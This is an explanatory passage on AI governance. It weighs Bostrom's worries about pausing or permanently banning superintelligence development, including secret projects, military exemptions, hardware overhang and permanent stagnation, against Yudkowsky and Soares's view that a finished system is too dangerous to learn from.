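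A ban could slow safety work. If Bostrom is right that people will learn most from a finished system, researchers who are forbidden to build anything close to one will learn slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a finished system is too dangerous to learn from.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, a national security exemption might turn AI over to the military, and enforcement might require a powerful system of control. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited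 time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He also fears that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, but as a critic of the paper pointed out, this seems less pressing than it did in 2023.

Bostrom's greatest fear about a ban on AI is that it would never end. In the UnHerd interview, he said it would be "tragic" if people never developed advanced AI, because he thinks every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence. He worried that AI might become so stigmatised that it would be permanently banned, and humanity might then die out in some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* notes that he raised this only after spending about 80 percent of the interview on existential risk. He also considered a permanent ban unlikely and thought people should be slightly more worried about AI than they were.

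If he is right about great futures, never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe by definition, since it would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2013 paper classes this as "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Others think people could achieve much of what is worth having with better medicine, greater human intelligence and less powerful AI. But humanity would still need to reduce the background risk. If that risk is 0.2 percent a year, humanity has about a 70 percent chance of surviving a 178-year ban on superintelligence and a 14 percent chance of surviving a 1,000-year ban.

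A long ban on building superintelligence and a permanent one look the same for the first century or two. They differ in whether people keep the ability to end the ban, and a government strong enough to enforce it everywhere might take that ability away. A treaty that lapsed unless each generation renewed it would reduce that danger, but it would also give each generation a new opportunity to build superintelligence too early.
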